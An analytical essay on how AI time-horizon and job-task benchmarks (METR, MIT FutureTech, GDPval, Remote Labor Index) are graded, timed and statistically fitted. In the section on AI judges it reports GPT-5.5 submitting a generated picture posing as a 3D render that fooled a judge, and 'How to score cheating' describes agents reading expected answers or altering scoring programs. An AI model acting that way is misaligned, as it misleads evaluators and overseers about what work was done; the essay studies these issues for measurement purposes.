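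The standard of success matters too. A model loses a GDPval comparison whenever the expert prefers the professional's work, even if the model's work is usable. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts review the work on which GPT-5 had lost. These experts rated about 29% of it bad or catastrophic, and most of the rest acceptable but weaker than the professional's. If only bad and catastrophic work counted as failure, GPT-5's success rate would rise from 39% to about 82%. The MIT survey's main threshold is also whether work is usable, so its high success rates don't contradict GDPval's lower ones.

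Both benchmarks have grading problems. GDPval's experts spent over an hour on each comparison, yet agreed with one another 71% of the time. If every disagreement came from a mistake, and experts were equally likely to err in either direction, each would be wrong about 18% of the time. Errors of that size would flatten a slope by about a third. Some disagreements will reflect taste, however, and those may have no correct verdict.

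Evaluators for the Remote Labor Index agreed 94.4% of the time, but that figure is weak evidence of how well they recognise good work, because nearly every project failed. Two people who each accepted 2.9% of projects at random would agree just as often. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as AI work improves and obvious failures disappear.

The two benchmarks also differ in how success varies with task length. Patwardhan and colleagues report that win rates are highest on tasks of under 2 hours and fall steadily as tasks get longer. The Center for AI Safety finds no such fall on the freelance projects and concludes that a time horizon is the wrong summary for them. For example, models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can produce in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

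That result is based on only about 38 projects that Claude Fable 5 completed out of 240, so its slope has a margin of error of roughly ±0.6. A flat line is compatible with the −0.27 in the MIT survey but hard to reconcile with METR's −1.08. Judging the complete result against a professional's therefore does not by itself produce a steep curve.

### When a program or a model is the judge

Human judgment is expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with an AI agent that opens both deliverables and decides whether a client would accept the AI's work. The researchers set the agent's threshold so that its pass rate for four earlier models matched the 3.3% from human judges, then applied it to two newer models.

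| | Human evaluators | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

The judge passed at most about 3% of the earlier models' failures, but at least 11% of the newer models'. Better models produce failures that are harder to recognise. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to model a redesigned bathroom in 3D and render it. It made a crude 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that wasn't a render of it. A judge has to open the 3D file to catch this.

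An AI judge could therefore exaggerate progress even if it ranks models correctly, as this one largely did. Success rose about sixfold between the earlier models and Opus 4.8 according to the AI judge, but two and a half times according to the human judges. GDPval's automatic grader came closer to human judgment, agreeing with experts 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute for them. The same risk applies to Anthropic's usage data, because Claude judges the transcripts. A new model's success rate could rise only because its mistakes are harder to spot.

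Automated tests are more consistent than an AI judge, but they can still accept work that a person would reject. In follow-up research, METR found that agents score substantially lower when people assess the work as a whole. METR's time horizons therefore overstate how much of an agent's output a colleague could use without fixing it.

Human review would lower METR's curve, and could make it steeper or flatter depending on which work the reviewers rejected. Suppose tests pass 88% of a model's work on 10-minute tasks and 12% on 1,000-minute ones, which is a slope of −2. If reviewers rejected half of the passing work at both lengths, the rates would fall to 44% and 6%, the slope would flatten to about −1.3, and the model would no longer have a 50% horizon. If they rejected a fifth of the passing short work and four-fifths of the passing long work, the slope would steepen to −2.3. The second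 case seems more likely because long projects have more room for problems that tests miss, but confirming this would require rejection rates at different lengths.

### Tools, time and money

The studies also differ in what they let a model do. In the MIT survey, the model gets one prompt and writes one answer. METR's agents can run commands, read error messages and try again, while Anthropic's chat users can correct Claude as it works. Tools can help most on long tasks, where an agent has more chances to find and fix its own mistakes. But an agent also has to carry out every step, while a model that writes one answer may only have to describe the steps. These differences could therefore make METR's curve either steeper or flatter than MIT's.

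The wording of a prompt can change a model's measured performance. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt telling it to turn its files into images and inspect them before submitting. With this prompt, GPT-5 inspected its work in 97% of attempts, up from 15%, the squares disappeared, and its win rate rose by 5 percentage points. A gain of that size would lengthen the 50% horizon by about a quarter on a steep curve and about fivefold on a curve as flat as MIT's.

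In another test, Patwardhan and colleagues shortened the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. The MIT survey and METR's tasks both supply the necessary information, so neither shows how steeply success would fall if longer tasks also left more for the model to find out.

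The harness for the freelance projects changed a lot between results. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had a one-hour limit for projects that had taken people a median of 11.5 hours, and little of the relevant software was preinstalled. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours and provided more than 30 professional applications. A second agent criticised each draft, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out.

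The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore combines better models with better conditions. The longer time limit and additional software don't explain the whole rise, since Claude Opus 4.5 had both and scored only about 4%. Comparing Claude Opus 4.8, at 8.3%, with Fable 5, at 15.8%, gives better evidence of a difference between models because both used the same software. But Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, while Opus 4.8 had $50. The Center for AI Safety set the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more per unit of text, and tried to choose limits that few projects would reach.

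Mazeika and colleagues also ran one model, GPT-5, in two harnesses. It completed 1.7% of the projects when it worked through typed commands and 0.8% when it operated a graphical desktop. That is about four projects versus two, so the difference could be due to chance. The two versions also scored almost the same when evaluators compared agents' work in pairs. Mazeika and colleagues expect harnesses built more closely around each model to do better.

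METR chooses a suitable harness for each model by trying several on a small set of practice tasks, and it fixes problems unrelated to the model's ability. This makes each horizon a better estimate of what the model can do, but growth in the horizon also reflects improvements in the harness. That is appropriate for forecasting what people will be able to do with AI, but less suitable for judging how much the models themselves have improved.

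### How to score cheating

A capable agent may pass a test without doing the task, for example by reading the expected answers or changing the scoring program. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to look for such attempts. Several people then review the suspected cases and decide whether to change the score.

How a study counts cheating can change a horizon a great deal. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts at 16-hour tasks, completes 40 honestly, cheats in 30 and fails the other 30. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating attempts are left out and 70% if cheating counts as success. With a slope of −2, the 50% horizon would be about 10, 22 or 42 hours, respectively.

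The lowest and highest figures are about two doublings apart, which is about six months of progress if horizons double every 89 days. The two higher figures are above 16 hours, the longest horizon that METR's tasks can measure reliably.

For an employer, a cheating attempt is a failure because the work isn't done. But counting it as a failure may underestimate the model's ability, since a model that took a shortcut might also have been able to complete the task properly. Leaving out those attempts can make the model's time horizon look too long, because if it cheats mainly on tasks it can't do, the remaining attempts come disproportionately from tasks it can. To measure what the model can do without cheating, METR would have to close the loopholes and run the tasks again.

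## How long the task takes a human

A model's horizon is a length of human work, so it can't be more accurate than the human times used to calculate it. If every human time in METR's task set were halved, every model's horizon would be halved too, even though the agents had passed and failed the same tasks. Errors in the human times can also flatten the curve of success against task length, because they place tasks at the wrong lengths.

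### Four ways to time a task

METR uses timed results to measure how long a task takes a human. Where it has none, researchers estimate the time, sometimes with an expert's help. The MIT survey uses workers' reports, and Anthropic uses estimates from Claude.

By comparing successful attempts at the same task, METR found that about 80% of single timed attempts fall within a factor of three of the task's true length. On tasks with both estimates and timed results, it found that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four. The median error is a factor of about 1.7 for a single attempt and about 2.0 for an estimate. An estimate is therefore only slightly less accurate than one timed attempt, but averaging three attempts reduces their median error to about 1.35. METR could check estimates only on tasks that someone had completed, so they may be less accurate on the uncompleted tasks that need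 them most.

People who estimate times may also have a different worker in mind. SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, comes with estimates of how long each problem would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. Kwa and colleagues had their own testers do six of the problems. The four estimated at less than 15 minutes took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes. The two estimated at 1 to 4 hours took between 2 and 3 hours.

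The workers in the MIT survey know the job, so their time estimates have an advantage over a researcher's. But the scenarios were invented by GPT-5, and only one worker estimated the time for each, so we can't tell how much two workers would disagree. Most workers gave their estimates after reading the AI's answers, which could have influenced them. Mertens and colleagues found little sign of this, with a slope of −0.26 for estimates given before reading the answers and −0.27 for estimates given after.

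The same worker also rates the answers, so errors in the time estimates and the ratings could be related. A fast expert might report a short time and mark strictly, while a less experienced worker might report a long time and mark leniently, which would flatten the curve. When Mertens and colleagues controlled for workers' demographics, including their expertise relative to their peers, the slope moved only to −0.24, making the curve even flatter.

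Anthropic averages Claude's estimates over at least 100 conversations for each O*NET task, which mostly cancels independent errors but not a consistent bias. Suppose a model estimates 1.5 hours for work that takes 1 hour and 7 hours for work that takes 10. The estimates span less than a fivefold range instead of a tenfold one, so a true slope of −0.6 comes out as about −0.9. If the model instead exaggerated the differences between short and long work, the curve would look too flat.

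### What METR's conventions do to the times

A task has no single correct human time, even when people have been timed doing it. The table shows the main choices behind METR's figures, which come from Kwa and colleagues and a later METR note by Thomas Kwa.

| METR's choice | Effect on human time | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of successful attempts | shorter | an ordinary mean would be about 25% longer |
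| Leaving out failed attempts | shorter, mostly on long tasks | unknown |
| Skilled professionals as testers | shorter than for average engineers, longer than for top ones | unknown |
| Testers who don't know the code | longer | 5 to 18 times on four real jobs |
| Including the time to read instructions | longer, mostly on short tasks | 25% to 75% of the time on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes |

Leaving out failed attempts matters most on long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeed. Suppose two testers finish a task in 4 and 6 hours, and a third gives up after 8. METR's method gives 4.9 hours. If the third tester would have needed 12 hours to finish, including that time would raise the estimate to 6.6 hours.

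METR left failures out of its task times because some testers lacked the right expertise and others gave up for reasons that wouldn't apply to an AI agent, such as boredom or better-paid work elsewhere. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to the testers, they got a 50% horizon of about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid testers for up to 8 hours on each task. They consider that figure artificially low. But if some testers failed because the tasks were hard, METR has underestimated how long the long tasks take people, and therefore how capable recent models are.

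Knowledge of the code has by far the largest measured effect on how long a task takes. Kwa and colleagues took real tasks from one of METR's own software projects and compared contractors with the staff who maintain it. Three tasks that took the maintainers 5 minutes each took contractors 69, 81 and 93 minutes. A fourth took the maintainers 20 minutes and a contractor 113 minutes, and the contractor's version still needed changes. The AI models' results fit the contractors' times much better than the maintainers'. On one of the 5-minute tasks, adding simple comments to ten files, the models failed all or nearly all of their 30 attempts.

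The difference matters to an employer because, if these ratios applied to other work, a model with a 2-hour horizon based on contractors' times would have a horizon of only 7 to 24 minutes based on the times of staff who know the code. Four jobs are too few to establish a general ratio, and METR designs its tasks to need little background knowledge, so the gap on its own task set should be smaller. Even so, METR's horizons measure task length by the time a capable newcomer would need.

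### Witkin's objection to the testers

Witkin considers METR's data on human completion times too poor to support any conclusion. METR recruited the 140 testers for HCAST, its main collection of software tasks, mostly through its employees' professional networks. Witkin calculates that the first study had about three successful attempts per task. He argues that so few people from one social circle can't represent software engineers, let alone humans in general.

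He also objects that METR paid testers $50 to $100 an hour, which rewards slow work. METR offered bonuses for success and speed, but only the fastest tester on each task received the speed bonus, so he thinks most testers earned more by taking longer.

A tester with nothing else to do could earn more by working slowly, but one who could move on to another task did better by working quickly. The bonus for success was half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people spent on the task. If the average was 4 hours, someone who succeeded in 3 hours earned 5 hours' pay, or 1.67 times the normal rate. Someone who took 6 hours earned 8 hours' pay, or 1.33 times the normal rate. Kwa and colleagues describe testers guessing or giving up early to get to tasks where they expected to earn more, which is the opposite of the problem Witkin fears.

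Witkin makes a stronger case when he says that the testers lacked relevant experience, citing the comparison with METR's maintainers. A specialist might need only 1 hour for a task that took a tester 5, so a model that can do the task may replace only 1 hour of the specialist's work. He is also right that METR's confidence intervals leave out any error in the human times, because METR keeps those times fixed when it resamples its tasks and attempts.

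Errors in the human times could also distort the trend if they vary with task length. Witkin suggests that specialists might save more time on long tasks than on short ones, where there is little time to save. If a specialist took as long as a tester on a 1-minute task but only 2 hours on an 8-hour one, with the saving growing steadily in between, a doubling time of seven months based on testers' times over that range would be nine months based on specialists' times.

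The comparison with the maintainers does not support this pattern. Their speed advantage was 14- to 19-fold on the 5-minute jobs and less than sixfold on the 20-minute one. If that held generally, METR's times would overstate the length of short tasks more than that of long ones, and progress would be faster than METR's trend shows. One 20-minute job is far too little evidence to tell whether it does. Still, Witkin's objection is much stronger against the horizon of any single model than against the long-run doubling time.

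### The long tasks that nobody timed

The share of METR's tasks without a timed result has grown. It was 12% in the first study (21 of 169 tasks). In Time Horizon 1.1, according to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the 228 tasks (about 66) have an expert's estimate instead. METR's staff timed all the tasks that take a few seconds, so about four in ten of the longer tasks have only an estimate.

Timed results are scarcest for tasks of 8 hours or more, where only five of 31 have them. Cost is one reason. Timing three attempts at each of 20 tasks that take 16 hours would require 960 hours of skilled work, even if every attempt succeeded, and METR's testers were usually paid for no more than 8 hours per task.

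The 8-hour human time for the RE-Bench research problems is also partly a convention, since it is the time limit METR gave the testers. The pass mark is the testers' average score, which may be higher because they could use AI tools.

Other researchers reuse these times. *Think Fast* (2026), a study of time horizons for models that answer without writing out their reasoning, includes 11 of METR's public task families and uses METR's published times for them. When no timed attempt at a task succeeded, the published time is based on a forecast by the task's creator. If that forecast is wrong, studies that use it share the error, so their results can agree and still be wrong.

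### How random error flattens a curve

Suppose every task has a true length, but the recorded times are randomly too long or too short. The tasks recorded as longest will include many that are really of medium length, so a model will succeed on them more often than it would on truly long tasks. The tasks recorded as shortest will include some that are really longer, so success there will look too low. Both effects flatten the curve. Statisticians call this attenuation, and for a straight line it follows a simple formula:

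fitted slope = true slope × true variance ÷ observed variance

Variance here means the variance of the logarithms of the human times. It is the square of the standard deviation, a measure of spread. If the errors are unrelated to the true times, the observed variance is the true variance plus the error variance, and the fitted slope is the true slope multiplied by the ratio of true to observed variance. For example, if the true times have a standard deviation of 0.6 and the errors have one of 0.3, the variances are 0.36 and 0.09, so the fitted slope is 0.36/0.45, or 80%, of the true slope. Errors as widely spread as the true times would cut the slope in half. A logistic curve flattens slightly more than this formula predicts.

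Errors in task times matter more when they are large compared with the range of those times. METR's times run from about a second to 30 hours, so a twofold error barely changes the order of its tasks. In the MIT survey, 80% of the reported times lie between half an hour and 25 hours, so the same error would mix up short and long tasks much more.

### The 5.5-fold error in MIT's simulation

Mertens and colleagues tested whether attenuation could explain why their slope is only −0.27. They assumed that the true slope was −1.08, as in METR's data, added random errors to the times in their survey, and refitted the curve. They repeated this 1,000 times for each size of error. The slope flattened to −0.27 only when the median error reached a factor of 5.5, meaning that half of the times were too long or too short by more than that factor. They call this implausibly large and conclude that errors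 in the times are unlikely to explain the difference, though they accept that some attenuation is possible.

The simulation treats the workers' reported times as the true ones and adds errors to them, but the reported times already include any errors the workers made. With a median error of a factor of 5.5, the longest of the middle 80% of simulated reports would be roughly 2,000 times as long as the shortest, compared with 50 times in the survey.

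The calculation below, which doesn't appear in the MIT study, uses the formula to give a rough estimate of how much this matters. It assumes that the logarithms of the reported times follow a bell curve, and that the errors are equally large at all task lengths and unrelated to the true times or the ratings.

Under these assumptions, reported times with a 10th percentile of 0.5 hours and a 90th percentile of 25 hours have a standard deviation of about 0.66 in base-10 logarithms. For errors to flatten the slope from −1.08 to −0.27, the observed log times must have four times the variance of the true ones. If the reported times are the true ones, as in the simulation, the errors must have three times the variance of the reported log times. The median error is then a factor of about 5.9. Because errors flatten a logistic curve more, the required factor falls to the 5.5 that Mertens and colleagues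 found.

If the reported times already include the errors, the errors need to account for only three-quarters of the reported variance, and the median factor is then about 2.4.

| Assumed median error in reported times | Share of reported variance that is error | Fitted slope if the true slope is −1.08 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | −1.08 |
| factor of 2.0, as in METR's estimates | 47% | −0.57 |
| factor of 2.4 | 75% | −0.27 |

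An error of 2.4 is much more plausible than one of 5.5 because it is only a little larger than the error in METR's own estimates, but it would still have a strange consequence. If three-quarters of the variation in the reported times were noise, 80% of the survey's tasks would really take between about 1 and 7 hours, even though they range from splitting a restaurant bill to designing a nine-month training programme.

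The differences between occupations make this even harder to accept. Healthcare support tasks take 1.3 hours on average, and architecture and engineering tasks take 21.3 hours. Random errors by individual workers can't produce a gap that large across hundreds of scenarios. A rough calculation from the averages of all 22 job families suggests that differences between families account for about a quarter of the reported variance. For the other three-quarters to be noise, all the tasks within a family would have to take the same true time.

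Attenuation could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it. If workers' reports are about as accurate as METR's estimates, errors in the reported times would flatten a true slope of −1.08 to −0.57, leaving it about twice as steep as MIT's −0.27 instead of four times as steep. Correcting MIT's slope for the same error gives about −0.51. Grading errors would flatten the curve further.

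The main uncertainty is how accurately workers estimate the time a task takes. They have done the job themselves, so they should be better judges than METR's researchers. But they answer quickly, without a timed result to check against, and some may have imagined a whole project while others imagined a short document describing it. Having several workers independently estimate times for the same scenarios would show how much they disagree, and timing people on a sample of those scenarios would show how far the estimates are from the actual times.

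### METR's correction for noise

Attenuation also affects METR's curves. METR estimated the effect with SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), which adds error to the human times because the existing error can't be removed. METR created 200 versions of its data at each of several levels of added error, refitted the horizons, and fitted a trend to the results. It then extended the trend back to estimate the horizons with no error in the human times.

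For Claude Opus 4.6, the correction shortened the 50% horizon and slightly lengthened the 80% horizon. The uncorrected 80% horizons in the table, and the uncorrected figures for the shared slope, are calculated from the percentage changes METR reports.

| Claude Opus 4.6 | Horizon before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| 50%, all tasks | 11 hours 59 minutes | 7 hours 38 minutes |
| 50%, private tasks only | 7 hours 11 minutes | 5 hours 20 minutes |
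| 50%, all tasks, same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes | 7 hours 51 minutes |
| 80%, all tasks | about 1 hour 10 minutes | 1 hour 16 minutes |
| 80%, private tasks only | about 51 minutes | 1 hour 1 minute |

The 50% horizon falls because tasks with the longest listed times are more likely than others to have times that are too high. A model that passes a task listed at 20 hours may have done work that takes a human only 10. The 80% horizon rises because some tasks listed as short are actually long, and a model's failures on them make it look less reliable at short tasks than it is.

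The corrected curve is steeper. The slope implied by the two horizons goes from about −1.4 to −1.8 when all tasks are included. Correcting METR's data for noise therefore moves its curve away from MIT's. (The −1.08 used in the comparison with MIT is flatter than either because it pools many models.)

These results are very uncertain because the method extends a trend into a region without data. When METR added about as much noise as the data already contained, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 rose by anywhere from 0% to 150%. METR thinks correcting for noise may lower the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but can't rule out any figure from 0% to 60%. The correction may also raise their 80% horizons by about 20%, with a plausible range from 0% to 50%.

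As a simpler check, METR also capped human times at 8 hours. This lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10% to 15% and had less effect on their 80% horizons and on older models. The drop doesn't prove that the original times were too long, because shortening accurate times would also lower the horizons. But some models kept 50% horizons above 8 hours, which suggests that a few wildly exaggerated times aren't the only reason for their long horizons. The cap can't correct errors below 8 hours, such as a 2-hour task listed as taking 6 hours.

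### Which errors could distort the trend

An error that multiplies every human time by the same factor changes the time horizons but not their doubling time. For example, using arithmetic instead of geometric means would raise METR's human times by about 25%. With horizons doubling every seven months, models would then reach any given horizon about two months earlier.

Random errors in task times also have little effect on the long-run trend. Kwa and colleagues multiplied each task's time by a random factor, based on how much their testers' times varied, and repeated this 10,000 times. The projected date for reaching a one-month horizon hardly changed.

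Near the limit of the task set, however, random errors in the human times can bias horizons in one direction. METR's correction for these errors had no substantial effect on the 50% horizons of models released before Claude Opus 4.5, but it cut Opus 4.6's by 36%. That is about two-thirds of a doubling, or two months of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. Random errors alone could therefore have made recent progress look somewhat faster than it was.

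Errors that grow or shrink with task length are more serious, and results on SWE-bench Verified show how large their effect can be. Horizons on that benchmark doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024's models on METR's tasks. Between Claude 3 Opus and o1, the horizon grew 62-fold on SWE-bench Verified but only sixfold on METR's tasks.

Kwa and colleagues think that errors in the estimated times may explain why progress looked faster on the benchmark. They treated problems in the shortest band as taking 3.9 minutes, but the four they timed took a geometric mean of 33 minutes, about eight times as long. Claude 3 Opus had a horizon of 50 seconds on the benchmark. Correcting for the same eightfold error gives 7 minutes, close to its 6.4 minutes on METR's tasks. The estimates were probably much more accurate for problems near o1's horizon of 51 minutes. Claude 3 Opus's horizon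 would therefore be too short and o1's about right, which would exaggerate the improvement between them. Four timed problems are a small sample, but the explanation fits both models.

METR's long-run trend is less sensitive to errors in human completion times because its tasks vary widely in length, by a factor of roughly 10,000 according to Kwa in the METR note. If the times were right for the shortest tasks and gradually became three times too long for the longest, the true doubling time would be about 14% longer than the measured one.

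The same reasoning gives much weaker support to the recent acceleration. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew from about 1 hour to about 12 hours. If METR's times were right for 1-hour tasks but twice too long for 12-hour tasks, the true growth would be sixfold and the doubling time about 39% longer. The error could equally go the other way. METR's testers don't know the code, so its times are too long for judging how much work a model saves an expert who does. METR also leaves out failed attempts, which makes its times too short. Nobody has measured how either effect changes between 1-hour and 12-hour tasks.

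## How the statistical model shapes the result

After researchers time the tasks and score the attempts, they choose a specification: the curve they fit, the variables in it and the AI models whose results they combine. Reasonable specifications usually give similar success rates for the tasks in a study but can give very different horizons and doubling times.

### Two measures of pace

Mertens and colleagues expect gradual change, yet their doubling time of 2.7 months is far shorter than METR's seven. To estimate it, they add each model's release date to the logistic curve:

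log-odds of success = a + g × release date + b × log10(human time)

Here g is the yearly gain in log-odds and b is the slope. A year of progress adds g to the log-odds, and a tenfold increase in human time subtracts |b|. The success rate therefore stays the same if the logarithm of human time rises by g/|b| a year. A doubling raises that logarithm by log10(2), or 0.301, which is where the formula for the doubling time in years comes from:

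doubling time = |b| × 0.301 ÷ g

This is why replacing the survey's slope with −1.08 stretches the doubling time from 2.7 months to nine and a half.

The formula also works in reverse, converting METR's doubling time into a yearly gain in log-odds. The table shows this conversion for the 207-day doubling time in METR's first study, using a slope of −2, which is typical of individual models on METR's tasks.

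| | MIT FutureTech | METR, 2019 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Slope | −0.308 | about −2 |
| Doubling time | 2.7 months | 6.8 months |
| Yearly gain in log-odds | 0.41 | about 1.06 |
| Success a year later on tasks where it is now 50% | 60% | about 74% |

Horizons double more than twice as fast in the MIT survey, but success at a fixed task length rises more than twice as fast on METR's tasks. Even with the flatter slope of −1.08, METR's yearly gain would be 0.57, above MIT's. Mertens and colleagues place their rate of improvement at the upper end of existing estimates, but that holds only when the rate is measured by doubling time.

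They explain the reason for caution with a diagram in which a tiny upward shift of an almost flat curve increases the horizon enormously. Among their job families, for example, healthcare practitioners have a slope of −0.06, so a yearly gain of 0.411 would double the horizon every 16 days. The doubling time also shortens at higher standards of quality, to 2.4 months for average-worker quality and 1.6 months for superior quality, even though failure rates take longer to halve at those standards.

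This is why Mertens and colleagues prefer to report the change in success rates. That measure also has a problem, because it depends on the starting success rate. A log-odds gain of 0.411 adds 10 percentage points to a 50% success rate but only 3 to a 90% one. Reporting the gain in log-odds avoids both problems, although few readers have an intuition for it.

### Horizons on a flat curve

Mertens and colleagues don't report a 50% horizon for their pooled curve, but anyone can calculate one. The curve is:

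log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log10(minutes)

The log-odds reach zero, the value for 50% success, when the logarithm is 1.02/0.27, or 3.78, which is about 6,000 minutes or 100 hours. They reach 1.386, the value for 80% success, when the logarithm is −1.36, which is less than 3 seconds. The 50% horizon is therefore more than 100,000 times as long as the 80% horizon, whereas in METR's first study it was four to six times as long. Almost all the tasks in the survey take between 6 minutes and 5 days, and success stays between 50% and 80% for most of that range. Neither horizon describes a task in the survey that a model could do at the corresponding success rate.

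Such a horizon is unstable, because the same calculation gives different results for different parts of the survey. The horizons in the table are again calculated from the published curves.

| Curve | Success on 8-hour tasks | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All ratings, usable as delivered | 57% | about 100 hours |
| Raters who saw the answers in a fixed order | 55% | about 30 hours |
| Raters who saw the answers in random order | 58% | about 165 hours |
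| All ratings, average-worker quality | 47% | 2 to 3 hours |

The two groups of raters give success rates that differ by 3 percentage points on tasks that take a day, but their horizons differ more than fivefold. Raising the standard from usable to average quality lowers the success rate by 10 percentage points and cuts the horizon from 100 hours to less than three.

For a leading model released in August 2025, the equation with release dates gives a 50% horizon of about 1,300 hours, or nearly eight working months. GPT-5, which came out that month, has a horizon of about three and a half hours in METR's revised results. The equation reaches 50% at a task length far beyond the longest tasks that raters saw, so it does not show that GPT-5 can do half of all eight-month office projects.

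Within the survey's range, the choice of curve matters little. Mertens and colleagues also grouped the tasks by length and drew a straight line through the average success rates, which fell by 5 to 6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in human time. The complementary log-log curve gave a similarly gentle decline. The curves diverge only near 0% and 100%. Most of these tasks have success rates between 44% and 67%, where a logistic curve is almost straight, so the data can't distinguish it from other shapes.

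### What pooling does to a slope

A single curve fitted to both weak and strong models can be flatter than the curve of any individual model. Suppose two models both have a slope of −2, one with a horizon of 10 minutes and the other with a horizon of 1,000 minutes. On 10-minute tasks they succeed 50% and 98% of the time, an average of 74%. On 1,000-minute tasks they succeed 2% and 50% of the time, an average of 26%. A curve through the two averages has a slope of about −1.05, which describes neither model because much of the variation in the combined data comes from the difference between them.

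The slope of −1.08 for METR's data seems to come from such pooling. Mertens and colleagues attribute it to Kwa and colleagues, whose method gives each model its own slope, but don't explain where the single number comes from. The slopes implied by METR's published horizons are all steeper than −1.08.

| METR's results for | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Implied slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | −2.3 |
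| Claude Opus 4.5, original estimate | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | −1.35 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | −1.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, same slope for every model | about 8 hours 20 minutes | about 1 hour 36 minutes | −1.9 |

It would be hard to get −1.08 from these models without mixing their results with those of much weaker ones.

Pooling could also have flattened the MIT curve, so Mertens and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each AI model. With a few exceptions, these were no steeper than the pooled curve, and even the steepest were much flatter than METR's. They also added controls to the pooled curve. Once they had controlled for the raters' characteristics, giving each AI model its own level of success barely changed the slope, from −0.24 to −0.25. Only the occupation controls flattened it much, to −0.17, because of the task mix.

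Pooling has so little effect in the survey because its models are much closer in ability than METR's. On METR's scale, GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of more than 10,000, which is almost 9 units of log-odds at a slope of −2. In the survey, a model released a year later is ahead by about 0.4 units. Even if two models that each have a slope of −0.27 differ by a whole unit, pooling them only changes the slope to about −0.25.

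Pooling the AI models can't explain the difference between the two studies, because correcting for it makes the difference larger. The pooled slopes differ by a factor of four. When the fit gives each AI model its own level of success, the slopes are about −0.25 and −1.9, which differ by a factor of more than seven.

### METR's correction and its alternatives

In early March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted its curves. It had been using regularization, which penalizes large parameter values to keep the curves from fitting noise. The penalty applied to the square of the slope, so it made every curve flatter. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

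A flatter curve lengthens a strong model's 50% horizon if it lies among the longer tasks, and shortens a weak model's if it lies among the shorter ones. This happens because the fit still has to match the model's overall success rate, so the curve pivots somewhere near the middle of the tasks. The mistake therefore exaggerated both the latest horizons and the growth between early and late models. It also made 80% horizons too short, especially for older models. The original estimates for Opus 4.5 predate the fix, so its true slope is probably somewhat steeper than −1.35.

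METR then fitted 11 alternative curves to test how much other choices matter. The alternatives included a logistic curve that never predicts more than 99.5% success, the Weibull curve from survival analysis, and several methods that assume no particular shape. Results varied most for Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon is closest to the length of the longest tasks in the set. Its 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about 2. Most alternatives gave a shorter 50% horizon and a longer 80% horizon than the standard curve.

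The table shows four of the curves. The uncorrected values are calculated from the percentage changes METR reports, except for the standard 50% horizon. The last column allows for random errors in human times.

| Curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 50% horizon after noise correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard logistic | 11 hours 59 minutes | 1 hour 10 minutes | 7 hours 38 minutes |
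| Logistic with 99.5% ceiling | 11 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 17 minutes | 7 hours 4 minutes |
| Weibull | 11 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour 8 minutes | 6 hours 49 minutes |
| Logistic with shared slope | 8 hours 20 minutes | 1 hour 36 minutes | 7 hours 51 minutes |

After the correction, the four 50% horizons are within about an hour of each other. This agreement is some reason to prefer an estimate of 7 to 8 hours rather than 12 hours, although all four rely on the same uncertain correction.

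### How a failure on an easy task lengthens the horizon

The standard curve is sensitive to failures on tasks that should be trivial. METR chooses the horizon and slope that make the observed passes and failures most probable, and this method heavily penalises a curve that gives a low probability to what happened. The penalty for each outcome is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the curve gave it. If the model fails a task that the curve gave it a 50% chance of passing, the penalty is 0.69. If the curve gave it a 99.9% chance, the penalty is 6.9, ten times as much.

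A steep logistic curve predicts near-certain success on tasks far below a model's horizon. Models occasionally fail such tasks, and these failures incur large penalties under a steep curve, so the fitted curve is flatter. METR also has no tasks longer than 30 hours, where failures would lower the curve. As a result, the fitted curve crosses 50% at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one than a steeper curve would.

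As a test, METR recalculated the time horizons of Opus 4.6 after counting every failure on tasks under 15 minutes as a success. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was better than the real one. The 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over 2 hours. METR found no other model whose 50% horizon fell substantially in this test.

A few mistakes on tasks that take only minutes make the model look better at long projects, which is perverse for someone deciding whether to trust it with a day's work. This mostly affects models at the edge of the task set, but those models attract attention and determine whether progress appears to be speeding up.

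### One slope for every model

To choose between the curves, METR tested their predictions. It left out one family of similar tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the rest, and predicted the model's results on the omitted family. The logistic curve with a single slope for all models did best on both measures of error. METR had first tried moving the individual slopes partway towards their average, and the predictions improved the closer it moved them.

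This suggests that the differences between METR's individual slopes are mostly noise. Each model keeps its own horizon, so sharing one slope doesn't flatten the curve as some kinds of pooling do. In their reanalysis of METR's data, Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with 26 AI models, and the shared slope did better on 11 of 12 measures of predictive accuracy.

The shared slope also affects the estimate of recent acceleration. It puts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 8 hours instead of 12, which removes about half a doubling, or six to seven weeks of progress at a doubling time of 89 days. The standard method gives a longer 50% horizon when a new model's own slope happens to be flat.

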